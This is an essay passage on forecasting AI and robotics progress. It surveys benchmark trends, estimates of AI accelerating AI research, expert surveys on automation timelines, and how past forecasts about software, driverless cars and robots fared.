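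There are many recent robotics scores, but they were measured under conditions too different to show a trend, and a plot of them by date would mostly show changes in the rules. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 22.5% on RoboDojo when it controlled the arm directly, 46.9% with tools built for the benchmark's own tasks, and 85.0% with a later set of tools and about a page of guidance per task. Another system scored 47.1%, but only 1.0% under the benchmark's original limit on the number of steps.

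Berman and colleagues tested each model under the same conditions and still found uneven progress. Claude models improved in two jumps at steering a four-legged robot through a walking controller, and stayed level in between. During the level stretch, Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 at correcting incomplete turns, but the score for getting around invisible walls fell from 15% to 3%. An average can therefore stay flat while the robot becomes more useful for one job and less useful for another.

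### AI that speeds up AI research

The main reason to expect faster progress is that AI now does part of the research that produces better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times, and that it guessed AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

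METR has also begun to measure the effect directly in a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task is well suited to AI because the result can be scored by timing the script. If such tasks made up half of a researcher's work and the rest took as long as before, the work overall would go only about 1.3 times as fast.

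The same pattern appears in tests of the models alone. In a November summary, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. A fourth test, of models without outside tools, showed no clear acceleration, but Epoch AI had too little early data to be sure.

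Faster software research can still help in physical fields. On RoboDojo, much of the gain came from better tools around an unchanged model. Agents can write such tools, build simulators, and process recordings. But they can't shorten the time a cutter takes to wear out or get a trial slot at a car plant, so faster research should improve robot software well before it improves factory results.

### Costs, scarce data and the last few per cent

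Training costs could slow progress everywhere. Developers have been increasing the computing power used for training three- to fourfold a year. At threefold growth, a $1 billion budget becomes $81 billion after four years unless chips get cheaper. Reinforcement learning has a nearer limit. Developers could multiply its budget without spending much more overall while it was a small part of training, but once it takes up half the budget, they can at most double it without raising the total.

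Some analysts therefore expected a slowdown in 2026, but METR's doubling time of 3.6 months shows no clear sign of one. There is some evidence that spending more on running a model brings diminishing returns. In one robot test, giving Astra more time to reason raised its success rate from 72.7% to 74.5% but more than doubled the cost.

Robot data remains slow to collect. DROID, a well-known dataset, contains about 350 hours of robot activity that 50 people took a year to record. Recordings of touch are even scarcer.

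GPT-6 Astra's results weaken this argument. It scored 22.5% on RoboDojo, beating all 40 published robot-control systems, without being trained for those tasks. General knowledge evidently makes up for a good deal of missing robot data, but it helps less with movement. On RobotWorld, a broader benchmark, Astra solved 19% of the tasks but none of the 11 that involved walking or similar movement. In another broad test, the best model found the target object in 65% of attempts and finished the task in 17%.

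Speed is another obstacle. Grid Robotics reports that tasks in a test with a real robot took about 100 times as long as a person would need, mostly because of the model's thinking time. The total time would have to halve almost seven times to match a person's.

The last few per cent may also take longest because the remaining failures are the hardest to fix. In software, the horizon for 80% success is several times shorter than for 50%, although METR has found that the two grow at similar rates. If that continues, AI will become reliable later, but progress will not stall. By contrast, Naam's figures from OpenAI show slow growth at 80%, even though the success rate on longer tasks doubled. The OpenAI data cover only a few months and may include impossible tasks, but they come from real work, which is where reliability matters to a factory or a client.

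## Forecasts of general automation and how earlier ones fared

To estimate when machines will do nearly all work, a forecaster has to go beyond the measured trends and assume how far progress in software will carry over to physical work and how quickly employers will use what the machines can do. Much of the disagreement about general automation comes from those two assumptions.

### All jobs together, or office work first

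According to Karvonen, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to automate nearly all jobs, including physical ones, at about the same time, which would put everyone "in the same boat". Karvonen gives no date for this prediction. Amodei has worried about a future in which AI automates only 30% of jobs, because that would set the people who lost their work against those who kept it. He does seem to expect some jobs to go early. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years.

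Karvonen expects a period of unknown length in which AI takes over much remote work while skilled physical jobs stay largely as they are. He thinks politics could prolong this period, because machinists and builders who had watched office workers lose their jobs might oppose further AI research before AI could take theirs. But if AI did most of the office work, factories could become the bottleneck in technology and defence. That would favour countries with a strong industrial base, such as China, and give other governments a reason to continue the research despite the opposition.

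AI's progress in office work looks broad. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The improvement was gradual across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. If the trend continues, AI will succeed at most text-based tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030. This fits Amodei's view on text-based work, but the study leaves out manual work. It also counts output as a success if it is "minimally sufficient", a lower standard than most clients pay for.

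People's expectations of AI depend partly on their jobs. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026), a survey, found that more than half of Anthropic's staff thought AI would be able to do at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030. Only 5% of US workers expected this of their own jobs. Both groups could be right, because US workers include nurses, drivers and machinists, whose work differs from that of Anthropic's staff. But the staff were also more optimistic about AI itself. About 91% of them expected it to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

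### From automated research to robot factories

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to automate AI research first and other office work soon afterwards. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues from the group predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. By this they meant that an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The forecast is about what AI will be able to do on a computer, and does not cover physical work or how much work employers will hand over.

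Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when limited to simulated futures that match METR's estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic.

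That estimate influenced the forecast more than any other evidence. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down substantially. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

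Some writers expect automated research to transform physical work soon afterwards. Newman describes a widespread belief among AI developers in San Francisco that robots will soon do all physical labour, including building more robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought set out the steps in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). First, AI directs human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and robot factories copy themselves about once a year.

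Doubling every year is extremely fast for heavy industry, but the starting point is small. Manufacturers were shipping about 50,000 humanoid robots a year in 2026. If the world started with 50,000 robots and that number doubled every year, it would reach about 800 million after 14 years. If converted car plants could supply the first 10 million within a year, reaching 800 million would take a little over seven years in total. Even at these rates, and even if the robots were good enough to do the work, most physical jobs would outlast office jobs by several years.

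Bank of America forecasts slower growth, to 3 billion humanoids by 2060, according to Fortune (2026). From the same starting point, the number would have to double about every two years. The bank acknowledges that technology, regulation and economics could all hinder this growth.

### Slow spread through institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI's abilities may improve quickly. But they argue that developers still have to turn those abilities into dependable products, and that organisations have to change how they work before they gain much from the products. Electricity spread through industry in this way. Factories that only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners rearranged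 their factories around many small motors.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predicting events) compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. He expects nearly all ride-hailing to become driverless eventually, but he thought the driverless share would stay below 7% in 2027 because companies have to expand city by city and satisfy one regulator after another.

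Narayanan and Kapoor's view is about work that machines actually take over, so it is compatible with a very early date for AI that could do it. Even if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about how most offices will operate in 2035. The two views conflict over whether AI could itself remove the delays in adoption, for example by redesigning a firm's procedures or starting new firms that have no old procedures to change.

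### What large surveys of experts predict

In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public when artificial general intelligence would exist. The panel's definition covers only non-physical work and requires AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

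The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such AI existed before 2100. If it did happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. When the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century is included, the experts' figures imply an even chance by about 2057 rather than 2050.

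That is roughly 30 years later than the date that Lifland and colleagues give about even odds. Definitions can't explain the difference, because Lifland and colleagues describe AI that beats top experts, which is a higher bar and should take longer to reach. The survey's timing may explain a little of it, because the panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic.

A larger but older survey asked 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 when they expected high-level machine intelligence. Their median answer was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts. Prediction markets and models based on computing power gave central estimates in the 2030s. These single years are less exact than they look. Each researcher gives only a few combinations of years and probabilities,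 and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts have to make judgment calls when they fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves.

| Forecaster | What machines would do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, as reported by Karvonen | Nearly all jobs, including physical ones | No date |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Be able to do all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
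| Davidson and Hadshar, 2025 | Run factories that copy themselves | About one copy a year, once AI has automated thinking |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Transform the economy in practice | Over decades |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Be able to do nearly all non-physical work at a limited cost | 80% chance before 2100, with a median of 2050 if it happens |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2047 |
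| AI researchers, 2023 | Be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Median 2116 |

### Recent AI forecasts were mostly too slow

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd, who was more optimistic than most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it typically took six to 18 months.

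The table combines examples from Todd with two from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). *AI 2027* is the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of very rapid progress.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
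| AI solves a major open maths problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 74.5% |
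| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion in 2025 (*AI 2027*) | About $20 billion |

The forecasts were furthest off in maths. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthroughs, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

Not all forecasters expected too little AI progress in 2025. Participants in a forecasting survey for that year were about right on test scores but underestimated revenue, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their median date for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* says the survey was partly designed to track the worldview behind *AI 2027*. It may therefore have attracted people who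 already expected fast progress, an expectation that proved correct that year.

Progress has been slower than *AI 2027* predicted, but not by much. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in February 2026 that progress on measurable questions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to 75% using data up to July. Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved back and forth. The scenario gave 2027 as the most likely year for full automation of coding. By the start of 2026 his median was late 2029, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it forward to mid-2028. In November he expected the superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027.

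Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to correct an error by the right amount. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By February a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecast already felt "much too conservative" and raised her guess to over 100 hours. In November METR measured up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. The change of tasks makes the comparison imperfect, but her January forecast looks closer than her revised one.

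Confident sceptics have also done badly. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, the programmer Dan Luu checked the claims of Zitron, a widely quoted critic of AI companies. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Its revenue then grew by 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Luu had earlier found that the predictions of well-known futurists were generally wrong too.

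Todd's review gives mixed support to the view that AI will spread slowly. AI sales and everyday use grew faster than most forecasters expected. But most also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and so far they have been right. Even AI sales of $100 billion a year would be less than a thousandth of the world's output.

### Robots and driverless cars were mostly late

Forecasts about machines in the physical world have a very different record. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Sixty years later, robots still struggle with simple physical tasks such as screwing in a light bulb.

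Driverless cars are the best-documented recent case. In 2016 Ford said it would have a fully autonomous car without a steering wheel in ride-hailing services by 2021. In 2022 it closed Argo AI, the company it had backed to develop the technology. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, so the basic ability arrived roughly when optimists had expected. But the service ran in one carefully mapped area with good weather, and Waymo needed years to expand to other cities.

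Factory robots followed a similar course. Rodney Brooks's company launched Baxter in 2012 as a robot that ordinary workers could train by moving its arms, but the company closed in 2018 after poor sales. In 2024 Musk said that Tesla would have useful humanoid robots working in its own factories in 2025. Tesla started producing its Optimus robot in California in October 2026.

These failures don't contradict Todd's findings, because most of the forecasts Todd scored were about test results or sales, and a model can get a record test score while still failing often. The forecasts about cars and robots were for products that had to work nearly every time, among people, under local rules and at an acceptable price. Even today's best software agents might seem behind schedule by that standard, because the tasks they can complete with very high reliability are much shorter than those they can complete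 50% of the time.

The forecasters were different too. Those who predicted driverless cars and useful humanoids too early were mostly selling them. Company leaders were also too early about AI software, but by less. In Todd's review, what they forecast took at most about three times as long as promised, while Musk predicted robotaxis within one year and even a small service took six. If typical experts had made the forecasts about cars, the two track records might look more alike.

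Robots have recently improved as quickly as other AI in simulated tests, so the record of other AI is the better guide to forecasts of test results. The history of driverless cars is the better guide to how many robots will do useful work in factories, because the same problems of rare failures, safety approval and site-by-site installation apply. Better AI could shorten the delays these problems cause, but so far there is little evidence from factories that it has.

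### Why forecasts are hard to judge

The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that could do every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second milestone should come no later than the first. The 69-year gap therefore reflects how people respond to vague wording more than it reflects what machines will be able to do.

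Even precise forecasting questions can cause confusion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a panel estimated that 23% of its own members would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario for AI progress was the closest match to reality. The Institute originally described this as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but a scenario can be the closest match even if several of its details are wrong. The Institute corrected its wording after a critic pointed out the error.

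A test stops being useful for forecasting once models solve nearly all of it. In February 2026, METR's test collection had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. With so few difficult tasks left, METR could say only that the model's time horizon was probably between 5.3 and 66 hours. That range covers about 13 months of progress at the growth rate METR later measured.

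Longer tasks may not fully solve the problem. Cotra points out that a project taking one person many months usually consists of shorter pieces that several people can do in parallel. If AI agents can reliably do each piece and coordinate the pieces, their measured time horizon could suddenly become very long, even with only slight improvement on each piece.

Forecasts can mislead when they use easily scored tasks to stand in for useful ones. When Karvonen tested models on the brass rod in 2025, many of them already matched some human experts on MMMU, a benchmark of questions about images, yet nearly all of them failed to describe the part. Forecasters who relied on the benchmark would have expected models to read the drawing easily.

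But a test can also be a better guide than forecasters think. Todd had expected a large gap between solving difficult maths problems with known answers and making new discoveries. AI made new discoveries soon after it mastered the tests, so his caution about the tests made his forecast worse.

The link between a test and a useful ability can be a guess. The AI Futures Project used time horizons to predict when AI companies would rather lose all their human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon this would require, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In early 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because a new model impressed him. He assumed at the time that horizons doubled every four months, so this change alone made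 the predicted date about six months earlier.

AI progress in digital work may carry over to physical work immediately, years later or not at all. For about two years before his test, Karvonen saw essentially no improvement in how well OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could see the brass part, even though the companies' models were getting much better at programming. A forecast that extended this flat trend would have missed the large gains in reading drawings in 2026. Those gains don't show whether the models have learned to clamp a slender rod.

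Outsiders also have fewer chances to check progress in robotics. Newman notes that there is no robot equivalent of ChatGPT that the public can try. Forecasters can test a claim about a chatbot in minutes but usually have to rely on the manufacturer for evidence about a humanoid.

Forecasts can confuse what AI will be able to do with how it will be adopted. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, counts this as a miss because radiologists are not obsolete. But Hinton's claim combined a forecast of how well AI would read images with a forecast of how many radiologists hospitals would need. The number needed also depends on the rest of a radiologist's job, who is liable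 for mistakes, and how many more scans doctors order when each one becomes cheaper.

Reviews of forecasts sometimes confuse feasibility with adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that the 2116 date for full automation of labour requires "economic deployment". Respondents to the survey were told to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. A reader of the review could conclude that researchers expect a 69-year delay between inventing the machines and using them, which the survey did not measure.

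Forecasters' apparent accuracy also depends on how strictly they are scored. By September 2026 the Ledger had judged five of the 11 forecasts it follows and counted four as misses, including Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and OpenAI head Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The Ledger grades only against the deadline and gives no credit for being nearly right. Todd, who looks at how late each prediction came true, counts company leaders among the better forecasters. An error of a year would be tolerable for an employer planning for 2030, but not for a company that had dismissed its programmers in 2025.
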